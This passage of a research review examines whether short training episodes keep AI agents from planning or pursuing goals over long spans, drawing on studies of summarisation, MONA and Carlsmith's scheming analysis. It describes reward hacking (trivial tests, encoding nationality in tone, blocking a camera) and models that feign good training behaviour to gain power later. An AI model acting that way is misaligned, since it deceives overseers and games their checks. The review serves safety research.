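Some researchers have tried training models to use long runs better, for example by choosing training problems that encourage exploration. According to Wu and colleagues, these methods, including e3 (Setlur and colleagues, 2025), work up to about three or four times the training budget and then level off. This limit applies to a single unbroken stretch of reasoning. Models can also work in other ways, so the limit offers only limited reassurance to a developer who relies on short tasks for safety.

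### Summarising and starting again

Wu and colleagues keep each stretch of reasoning within the model's training length by splitting the work into turns. In each turn, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens and then writes a summary of one or two paragraphs. The program discards the reasoning and starts the next turn with only the problem and the summary. Thirty-two turns amount to about 512,000 tokens of reasoning.

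The researchers tested this on the November 2025 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students:

| Set-up | Tokens of reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| Original model, with summaries | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| Model trained to use summaries | 192,000 | 66.3% |
| Model trained to use summaries | 512,000 | Nearly 70% |

More than half of the improvement came without any further training. The original model could make use of twelve times its normal budget once it was able to restart from a summary. An operator could add this procedure to a finished model with two prompts, one asking for a summary and one asking the model to continue from it.

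The rest of the improvement came mainly from training, which covered reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens. The model worked through three turns on each problem. The program then picked two of the summaries at random, had the model make eight new attempts from each, and rewarded each attempt according to whether its own answer was correct. None of these attempts exceeded 16,000 tokens, but one that started from the third summary followed up to 48,000 tokens of earlier reasoning.

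In a second stage of training, the program also stored the summaries and started later passes through the problems from them, so each pass could extend training up to three turns further into a problem. The rewarded attempts were short, but they began at many points along a much longer run, like the five-step walks from random places in the corridor example.

Starting from later points clearly helped. On AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, the second stage with stored summaries added 2.7 percentage points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 at 192,000, compared with only about 4 at 192,000 without them. On HMMT, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning capped at 32,000 tokens scored 60.2% when it used summaries, while the model trained with summaries scored 66.3%.

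The extra turns solved some problems that many separate attempts had not. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed to solve in any of 256 separate attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per run, the original model solved 20% of them in at least one of 16 runs, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. The researchers also classified what the original model did after reading a summary, and found that it most often checked earlier results and next most often tried a different approach.

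The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. Wu and colleagues expect the method to do worse on problems that require searching through many possibilities, because a short summary can't record everything the model has tried.

The reward also gives the model no reason to spend a turn on groundwork that helps only later, since each attempt is rewarded only if its own answer is right. In these runs, the model repeatedly tries to solve the whole problem, with better notes each time. An agent organising a conference, by contrast, has to do groundwork, such as sending invitations in the first week for an event three months away.

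### A research agent with a cap of 2,048 turns

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each turn, the agent receives the question, a report of its findings so far, and its latest action and the result. It rewrites the report and chooses another action, such as running a search, opening a page or running a short program. The agent program discards everything else, so the text the agent reads is about as long at turn 1,000 as at turn 10.

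The model first learned to imitate example runs, which averaged 3.7 turns. It then went through reinforcement learning with a cap of 32 turns, in which shorter successful runs earned slightly more. Chen and colleagues tested it on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take a lot of browsing to answer. It got 15.2% right with a cap of 32 turns and 42.5% with a cap of 2,048. (The paper gives the second figure as 50.1% in one passage, but as 42.5% everywhere else.)

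The larger cap of 2,048 turns is 64 times the one used in training, but the agent used only 80.1 turns on average, or two and a half times the training cap. With that average, no more than about 4% of runs can have used all 2,048 turns. Accuracy rose fastest between caps of 16 and 128 turns and then levelled off. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agent can work usefully at a few times its training length, but much weaker evidence that it can do so at 64 times that length.

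The score at 32 turns is probably low partly because some runs ended before the agent had found an answer. In those runs, the agent could benefit from a higher cap without becoming better at research, as long as it didn't get worse as it continued. Agents that keep their whole history often fail to do this. Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the same data but with its full history in view, and it scored 25.4% on BrowseComp. The agent with the report scored 37.3% with a cap of 256 turns, even though it had less room for text.

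The design also helped models that weren't specifically trained to use it. OpenAI's o3 gained 12.7 percentage points on BrowseComp when it worked from a report instead of its full history, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 19.2.

### Twice as many turns with the whole history

A longer run can also help an agent that doesn't use summaries, at least when the increase is modest. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications that an agent operates by writing code. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every automatic check and 0 otherwise.

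Long runs make training expensive, so the researchers allowed 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens in training and raised the limits to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens afterwards. The percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four runs, changed as follows:

| Test set | Training limits | Larger limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Challenge, which includes applications absent from training | 54.6% | 66.1% |

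The gains were mostly on the hardest tasks and the unfamiliar applications. Pu and colleagues raised both limits together, so we can't tell whether the agent needed more turns or more room for text.

Before reinforcement learning, the model's score on the normal test set rose from 22.8% to 32.4% with the larger limits, a bigger gain than the trained model's. The ability to use a longer run therefore didn't come from the reinforcement learning, although most of the final score did. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, a smaller model trained in a similar way with 80 turns rose only from 47.9% to 50.2% with larger limits.

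### A model that fails at twice its training length

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less successful case. The agents carry out a chain of table operations, such as changing a column of numbers, sorting the rows and removing some of them. At each step, the agent receives all the tables produced so far and two suggested operations, and must pick the one that comes next. The program rejects a wrong choice without changing anything, and the agent may make twice as many attempts as there are steps.

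The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned by imitating correct actions in 200 workflows of four steps. The table shows how many of 20 workflows the models completed at each length:

| Model and set-up | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, trained on 4 steps | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.7B, trained on 4 steps, only the relevant tables shown | Not reported here | 20 | 18 |
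| 1.7B, trained separately at each length | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 27B, not trained on workflows | Not reported here | 19 | 16 |

The model completed most 16-step workflows when it had trained on that length, so it wasn't simply too small for them. It also made errors when Nie and colleagues placed it in a correct state before each decision, so early mistakes spoiling later steps weren't the only cause of failure. In this test, it chose the right operation after the fourth step 68.8% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50.4% of the time in 16-step ones. Guessing between the two options would give 50%.

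As the workflows got longer, the text given to the model contained more and more tables. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next operation, the same model completed 18 of the workflows with 16 steps. Hiding the other tables also gives the model a hint about which operation comes next. To measure the effect of this hint, the researchers named the relevant tables but left all the contents visible. The model then completed 7 out of 20, so the hint explains only part of the improvement.

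In another experiment, Nie and colleagues trained three models on 16-step workflows with the irrelevant tables hidden, then tested them on 50 workflows of the same length. Each model completed all 50 when the tables were hidden and none when they were visible. Changing how the program presented the task was enough to cause complete failure.

These models learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the evidence of failure on longer workflows comes from one very small model. The 27-billion-parameter model completed 16 of the 20 longest workflows without any training on them, so the small model's failure doesn't show that large models trained on short tasks will fail the same way.

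The researchers also trained the larger model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 short test runs but only 5 of 30 that needed 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks also differed in kind, so length may not explain the drop. Training on a mixture of lengths made the model better at predicting the correct next action, but it completed fewer tasks overall, 27 of 90 compared with 46.

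### How mistakes add up over many steps

Even an agent that performs as well at step 100 as at step 1 is more likely to fail at a long task than a short one, because it has more chances to make a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest case, in which every step succeeds with the same probability p and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The earlier figure of about 37% for 100 predictions that are each 99% reliable comes from this formula.

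The same formula gives the length at which the agent's success rate falls to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 steps when it is 0.99 and 693 steps when it is 0.999. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Training on short tasks can therefore help an agent complete longer ones just by making each step more reliable.

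Real models can do better or worse than this formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At each turn, the model was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

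Accuracy fell as the runs went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the record contained no wrong answers, and it fell further as their share rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text consistently, so a text full of errors makes further errors more likely. Larger models were no less prone to repeating this pattern of errors.

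Models trained to reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. In a version of the test that asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could complete 432. Replacing earlier text with a summary might also help by removing the mistakes, but a false statement in the summary would carry over into every later turn.

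Agents can also do much better than the formula predicts if they can correct their mistakes. When the researchers placed the untrained 27-billion-parameter model in a correct state after the fourth step of the table workflows, it chose correctly about 82% of the time. If every mistake ended the run, it would get through the last 12 steps of a 16-step workflow only about 9% of the time. It completed 80% of these workflows because the program rejected wrong choices and let it try again. Every run included at least one rejected choice.

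### When practice on short tasks is enough

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when success on short tasks guarantees success on long ones. It covers programs that learn to reach a goal, such as one that steers a robot around a building, rather than language models. A policy π(a | s, g) chooses an action a from the current state s and the goal g. A distance d(s, g) measures roughly how long it takes to get from s to g.

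A policy has horizon generalization if being optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart makes it optimal for every start and goal, however far apart. Myers and colleagues connect this to a property they call planning invariance:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Here w is a waypoint that a planner picks on the way to the goal. For example, a traveller going from a village to a distant city may first have to walk to the railway station. A policy with planning invariance takes the same first step whether its goal is the station or the city, so dividing the journey into stages doesn't help it.

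One way to get this property is to have the policy follow a distance that obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

This means a detour through w can't be shorter than the direct distance. The distance can differ by direction, since walking uphill can take longer than walking down. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy which always picks the action with the shortest remaining distance can have planning invariance, and that it then generalises from short distances to long ones.

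The proof works by doubling. Suppose the policy acts optimally whenever the goal is less than 10 steps away. If a goal is 16 steps away, there is a waypoint 8 steps along the best route. Planning invariance means the policy acts the same way for the goal as for the waypoint, and it already acts optimally for the waypoint. The policy is therefore optimal for any goal less than 20 steps away, and the same reasoning extends this to 40, 80 and so on. Without planning invariance, a policy can be optimal over short distances but fail over longer ones.

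A learned policy will be imperfect, so Myers and colleagues also consider one that keeps only a fraction η of its success rate each time the distance doubles. They add up the success rate over all distances, counting the distance it has mastered as 1, and call the total the policy's reach. In the worst case, this is:

Reach = 1 + η / (1 − 2η), if η is below 1/2

With η at 0.1, the reach is 1.125, barely more than with no generalization. With η at 1/2 or above, the reach is infinite, because each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the one before. Even with infinite reach, success can be unreliable at long distances. A policy that keeps 90% of its success at each doubling succeeds about 35% of the time after ten doublings, at 1,024 times the original distance.

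The researchers report that existing quasimetric methods do generalise this way in high-dimensional environments. Language models aren't usually designed to enforce the same consistency, so the theorem doesn't cover agents built on them. But one of its assumptions is still useful for thinking about these agents, namely that the policy already succeeds over short distances from every part of the environment, including the parts it would reach only late in a long journey. An agent that has practised only the first hour of many projects doesn't meet this condition, however good it is at that first hour.

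### What separates the successes from the failures

How closely late steps resemble the steps in training explains these results better than the amount of extra length does, since one model improved at 32 times the length of its training attempts and another failed at twice its training length. In the mathematics and web-research experiments, the model worked from a short summary or report at every stage, so the hundredth turn looked much like the tenth. In the table workflows, each step added material that the model had never had to handle in its four-step training.

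AppWorld falls in between. The agent still improved as its history grew beyond its training length, but only over a doubling. Models also differ in how much unfamiliarity they tolerate, as the 27-billion-parameter model's results on the workflows show. A developer therefore can't work out a safe maximum length from the training cap alone. An operator may be able to make late steps look familiar again by adding summaries, even if the developer never trained the model to use them.

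The tasks limit what we can learn from these results about long-range planning. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, a web question usually has a short factual one, and automatic checks decide whether an agent has completed an AppWorld task or a table workflow. Most mistakes are also easy to recover from. An agent that follows a useless link can run another search, and a model that pursues a bad line of proof can abandon it in the next turn.

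None of the experiments involved a plan lasting months. Even over half a million tokens of reasoning, the model doesn't have to wait for anyone to reply, and its early steps don't rule out later options. The later stages of a real project also involve different kinds of problems from the earlier ones. An agent that is good at finding venues and inviting speakers may never have dealt with a caterer who cancels the day before the event, and a good summary of the previous eleven weeks won't give it that experience.

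Short training tasks could supply it, though, if they started in the middle of long projects. A developer might give an agent the notes from eleven weeks of someone else's work and an hour to deal with the caterer. The notes would resemble the stored summaries that helped the mathematics model. Training on many such hour-long tasks, drawn from every stage of a project, would come much closer to meeting the condition in the theorem.

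## Whether search extends foresight alone or also the agent's objective

A longer search can extend an agent's foresight, which is how far ahead it can predict the consequences of its actions. It can also extend the agent's objective, so that the agent acts to bring about outcomes further in the future. An agent organising a conference needs ten weeks of foresight to see that the overseas invitations have to go out today, but its only aim may be to get a good rating for today's work.

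Whether extra search extends the objective depends on what the search adds up when comparing courses of action. The 20-state corridor can illustrate both possibilities.

### A small reward now or a larger one later

As before, the agent moves one state to the right per step and receives a reward of 1 on leaving state 20, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that in state 1 it can instead take an immediate reward of 0.1, which ends the run. Moving right is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, so it is the better choice.

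Suppose also that the agent's value function counts only the rewards of the next five steps. It gives states 1 to 15 a value of 0. State 16, from which the agent can collect the reward on the fifth step, has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. An agent that relies on this value function alone expects no reward from walking on, so it takes the reward of 0.1.

Now give the agent an exact model of the corridor and a 15-step search, but leave the value function as it is. The search adds the predicted rewards along the way, which are all 0, to the discounted value of state 16:

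0 + 0.9¹⁵ × 0.9⁴ = 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135

The agent now walks on. A 14-step search would have stopped at state 15, found a value of 0 and taken the 0.1.

In this case, search extends the agent's objective as well as its foresight. It leads an agent that otherwise acts only for rewards within five steps to act for a reward 20 steps away, with no change in training. This happens because the search adds up every reward it can reach, and a deeper search reaches more of them.

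The discount factor still sets a limit. In a corridor of 23 states, walking on would be worth only 0.9²², or about 0.098, so the agent would take the 0.1 no matter how deeply it searched. Search also adds nothing to the objective if the value function is already correct. This is roughly true of AlphaZero, because its value function estimates the result of the whole game.

### A single score at the end of a short episode

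Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the agent receives a single score at the end. A search that stops before step T compares courses of action by the value function's estimate of this score, and a search that reaches step T compares them by the score itself. Deeper search can make the comparison more accurate, but it doesn't extend the agent's objective beyond step T, because the task defines no reward after that point.

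Suppose the agent in the corridor is scored on the reward it has collected after five steps. It scores 0.1 if it takes the small reward and 0 if it walks on, so it will take the small reward even if it can foresee the one at the far end.

This is a derivation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the search ignores everything after the episode ends. A language-model agent's search might extend past that point. Suppose a developer trains an evaluator to rate the situation at the end of an hour-long task. The evaluator will rate any situation it receives, including one the agent predicts for next year. An operator could have the agent compare year-long plans and choose the one with the highest predicted rating. The system would then have a year-long objective, although no training episode lasted more than an hour.

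### Goals within and beyond the episode

In the corridor, the objective is an explicit number in the program. A trained network that acts without such a search has no explicit objective to inspect. Training reinforces whatever tendencies led to reward, and those tendencies may amount to a goal that reaches further than the reward did.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. This strategy requires a goal that extends beyond the episode, since a system that doesn't care what happens after the episode has no use for power gained then.

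Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action over which training directly pressures a model to take the consequences into account. This is essentially the training horizon. If training runs from January to July, it can't penalise the model for ignoring consequences more than six months away. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the everyday sense, in which an episode is a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation.

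The two can differ. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues on a problem like this one. Each day, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. Simple agents trained by policy gradients, which directly reinforce actions that led to reward, took the point. But with some settings, agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by bootstrapping, gave the points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignores rewards in later episodes.

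A model trained over a short horizon may still acquire a long-term goal. For example, a model that learns to collect gold coins within ten minutes could acquire the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, which may earn just as much reward in training. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still have the goal of solving it after the time is up. A model may also measure time in tokens or mouse clicks, so a limit learned in those units may not correspond to any fixed period in the outside world.

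On the other hand, training does not directly push a model towards such goals, and it penalises them whenever they reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, which training would discourage. Developers can also look for such goals by offering the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and penalising it if it accepts. This works less well once the model understands it is in training, because a model with a long-range goal might then refuse the offer so that training doesn't change it.

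### Long episodes, and short episodes with distant aims

Carlsmith considers two ways developers might train a system for long-term work, one of which is to use long episodes of perhaps a month. This training rewards planning over a month, but it puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything later, and it penalises the model for giving up reward within the month for the sake of something further off. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it would already have much of what it needs to pursue a distant goal. He also has a "very hazy" intuition, which he doesn't know how to justify, that a model trained to care about what happens over a month or a year is more likely to extend that concern indefinitely.

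The other way is to use short episodes but reward the model according to where its actions seem to be leading. A company that wants an agent to maximise profit over a year can't run many year-long episodes, but it can have people judge after an hour whether the agent's work is likely to be profitable. In the five-step corridor, the agent would get a higher score the closer it got to the exit. It would therefore walk towards the exit, even though nothing after step five could affect its score.

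An agent trained like this might learn to care only about the judges' opinion, or about profit itself, in which case the length of the episode would no longer limit how far its goal reaches. Carlsmith also worries that such judgements can't distinguish well between similar long-term goals. Judges may be able to tell that a plan will probably make money in three years but not whether it will also do a lot of damage, whereas a reward based on the actual results could account for the damage.

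### MONA

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), uses a similar combination of short-horizon training and far-sighted judgement as a safety measure. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It is multi-step if it depends on at least two steps that achieve the result together but not separately.

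Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward and for all the later rewards it leads to. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises only:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action.

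In a companion post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as replacing foresight from optimisation with foresight from the reward. In the corridor, an overseer who knew about the exit could give the first step to the right an approval of 0.135. The agent would then walk on, even though it was trained to look only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval always equals the expected reward from the best possible play afterwards, MONA produces the best possible policy. If the approval comes from an expert's expected results instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

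The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code.

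In another experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. When one applicant's income barely exceeded her expenses, it described her finances favourably if she was Welsh and warned about her "extremely low margin" if she was English. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its results.

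The last setting is the most relevant to search. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. The researchers varied the span, which is the number of steps over which training added up rewards before relying on the overseer's approval. With accurate approval and the shortest span, the agent pushed in one box as intended. Longer spans made it more likely to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer span to do the task at all, but it still did well without cheating over a range of spans.

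The agent in this grid learned by a method that in effect uses a perfect model to look ahead exactly that number of steps. The experiment therefore resembles the corridor with the 15-step search, because the same rewards led to a more distant objective once the calculation covered more steps. The relationship isn't strict, however. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that optimises over one step earns 91 points and one that optimises over two steps earns −91.

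The approval also has to be independent of actual results. When the researchers based approval on the results of having a fixed copy of the loan model finish the task, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the reward hacking returned.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the perfect overseer in the grid with a learned one. In DeepMind's published data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Heath's best agent with a learned and calibrated overseer also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

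### What MONA removes and what it leaves

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that counts towards the choice of action. Under ordinary training, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would earn reward later. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

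A myopically trained agent may still be able to plan. It can behave sensibly over long periods, just as a model trained to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph, and it may even know how to carry out an undetectable trick. MONA is meant to remove its reason to do so. Farquhar and colleagues think that such agents could still be far more capable than humans, but they expect some loss of performance because an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that looks like a mistake.

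MONA also doesn't guarantee what goals the agent will have. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent's goals might differ from its reward, and that it might take a single step that commits its later selves to pursuing them. *MONA three month later*, the researchers' follow-up, says the method doesn't directly address goal misgeneralisation, in which training produces a goal other than the intended one. MONA can still remove some unwanted behaviour. When the researchers started with a grid agent that already blocked the camera, training it with MONA stopped it from doing so.

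MONA also applies only to training. If an operator later added a search that summed immediate rewards over many steps, the whole system would again choose actions for distant rewards, as in the corridor.

### Whether long-range ability makes long-range goals more likely

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) argues that it would be very surprising for an AI system to become good at long tasks without "wanting" more things. He says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long real-world tasks are full of unexpected obstacles, so a system that completes them has to keep finding its way back towards the result.

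Critics reply that this kind of wanting may not be dangerous. Suppose someone repeatedly tells a language model what has just gone wrong, asks it for the next step towards a goal, and carries out its answers. Together, the person and the model will overcome obstacles, but the model might pursue any other goal just as readily if asked. A commenter defending Soares's view in the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* accepts that language-model agents already want things and regards wanting as a matter of degree.

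Much of the disagreement is therefore about what else comes with this kind of wanting. By Soares's definition, an agent that makes a conference happen despite a cancelled venue and a missing speaker wants the conference. That doesn't imply that the agent wants anything after the conference ends, or that it would resist being given a different project.

Carlsmith gives an example of an AI system that uses long-term planning to serve a short-term goal. Someone asks the system for a legal and ethical plan to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. The system's only goal is the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions but can't come up with them, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion dollars. It plans a year ahead, but it has no reason of its own to protect the plan or gather power along the way.

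This depends on the person being able to judge the suggestions, and some long-term tasks may be too difficult for that. Carlsmith also accepts that developers may lack enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term, that someone could fairly easily turn such a system into one that pursues long-term goals, and that companies may prefer to train for long-term goals directly. He thinks people might well do so, even though much of the safety research he would want from such systems doesn't require long-term goals.

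Behaviour in training may not reveal which kind of goal a system has. Consider two agents at the start of the corridor, each able to see only five steps ahead. The first would value the distant reward if it could see it, and the second values only what it can collect within five steps. Both take the 0.1. If an operator then lets both see 20 steps ahead, the first walks on and the second still takes the 0.1. The extra search would reveal a difference between their goals that already existed.

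Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* explains why training might not determine which of these goals an agent acquires. Training favours motivations that lead to rewarded behaviour, and a desire for reward and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can both do this. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that motivations producing nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results in deployment.

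Goals may also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that systems whose motives are unambitious at first could develop long-term, coordinated ones during use, for example through text that copies of a system share. An agent that works from its own notes for three months has many opportunities to pass on a goal this way, even if each stretch of work is as short as a training episode.

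## The short-episode argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the short-episode argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent's training episodes are short.
2. An agent learns to plan well over a span of time only from feedback on results over that span.
3. Nothing at run time extends the span over which the agent can plan.
4. Therefore the agent can't plan over the spans that dangerous plans require.

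Barak and Edelman supply much of the case that long-range skill needs long-range feedback and that such feedback is hard to get, but they don't draw the final conclusion.

### Why long-range planning is hard to train

Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end that makes success impossible. In a task of 1,000 steps, the agent avoids every dead end only about once in 23,000 runs, so almost every run earns no reward and training has very little to reinforce. Barak and Edelman conclude that the signal from reinforcement learning may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. They suggest that chess largely escapes this problem because the rules allow few moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which isn't possible in a negotiation.

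Even a successful run gives little information about which actions mattered. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set-up where the agent receives a single reward at the end of the whole interaction, and zero for every token before the last. An agent rewarded this way for organising a conference would get one number for several thousand actions. It would take many more conferences to work out whether the early invitations or the late change of caterer accounted for the result.

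Those conferences would take a very long time. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba uses to train agents on large software projects. A model with 122 billion parameters attempted each project 16 times, and each update of the model used 32 projects, so 48 updates required 24,576 runs. The runs lasted 1.93 hours on average. If each had lasted three months, the same training would have taken more than 6,000 years of agent time. Even with the agents running in parallel, it would have taken four years, because the system gave them a new version of the model after every three updates, which makes 16 rounds of three months each.

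Short episodes can also completely hide slow changes in human affairs. A supplier who keeps receiving late payments may say nothing for months and then end the contract. An hour-long episode can include a late payment but not the eventual loss of the supplier. In chess, by contrast, everything that matters is visible on the board, so a learner can extend what it has seen in a few moves to a longer line.

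Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater skill would help much over long spans. Advanced weather models are much more accurate than simple ones a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks until, far enough ahead, they do no better than a rule of thumb. They argue that human decisions are similar. In Swedish army entrance tests, future heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above it. If running a large company depended mainly on processing information, they reason, the heads of companies should have scored higher.

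The test scores are weak evidence, since companies don't choose their leaders by such tests. Barak and Edelman also accept that someone may build an AI system that makes and carries out long-term plans, but they doubt that it would have a large advantage over people helped by AI systems with short-term goals. A safety case that relied on this argument would have to show that people could compete with the system, which is a different task from showing that it can't plan.

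### How long training episodes are in 2026

Some training episodes now last much longer than an hour. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on runs of about 700,000 tokens. Its agents built whole software packages from written descriptions, which takes hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones. For 61.1% of the projects with complete records, the longest run lasted at least four hours, compared with 9.5% for the smaller model. Over 48 updates, the larger model's score on NL2RepoBench, a benchmark of such projects, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

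Time limits still affected what these agents could learn. If an agent ran out of working time, the program scored whatever the agent had finished, so groundwork that didn't yet pass any tests would have earned no reward. If the overall limit ran out before the program had a valid score, it discarded the run. Many of the larger model's longest runs were discarded this way, so the model learned nothing from them.

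The size of the context window no longer limits the length of an episode. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained agents that summarise their history when the window fills up and then continue. The training covers both the work and the summaries, and it passes credit across summaries, so a success after the fifth summary can reinforce an action taken before the first. The method was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

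OpenAI discloses much less. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long-running tasks, and discusses models that may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. It mentions that OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, but doesn't give the length of any training episode. An outsider can't infer that length from how long the model runs, because a model working from summaries can run far past its training length.

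In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, roughly predicted that developers might run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", but not over a year. He was speaking for himself. The host, Robert Wiblin, wrote "a week at most" in his summary of the episode and presented this as current practice. Neither version describes what Google DeepMind does.

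Shah uses the figure to argue about a model's goals. He expects a model trained over a week to learn to seek reward within about a week, which would give it no reason to take over the world. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, but says we shouldn't expect this by default. His argument could therefore hold even if the model is good at planning over a year.

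Clock time is also an imperfect measure of an episode's length. A simulated company could go through a year of trading in an hour of training, so the agent would get feedback on decisions whose results arrived twelve simulated months later. How much it learned about real companies would depend on the quality of the simulation.

Episodes of a few hours are still short compared with a three-month project, so the premise holds for the systems whose episode lengths we know. But developers can change the episode length with the next training run. If a developer publishes nothing about episode length, we have no basis for assuming the premise holds for its system.

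### What an agent can learn without long episodes

Training over longer spans seems to help. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained for very long tasks, including PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. Variants trained over longer horizons scored higher. Li and colleagues trained a model to work with summaries. It scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 percentage points higher than the original model using summaries at run time without that training.

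The original model already scored 59.8%, so it had most of the ability before this training. The short-episode argument depends on the much stronger claim that a model can learn to plan over a span only from feedback over that span.

Language models are the obvious counterexample, since they learn about long projects from text though they are trained only to predict the next token. Short episodes can also reward knowledge about long periods. Suppose an agent has an hour to negotiate the price of a conference hall. It will do better if it knows that halls often stand empty in January and that a manager who has missed her yearly target may accept less. Training on such negotiations rewards accurate beliefs about the whole year, although it never gives the agent a reason to plan for the year.

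Training on text and short negotiations still leaves gaps, because much of what an experienced manager knows about a particular market may be unwritten and of no use within an hour.

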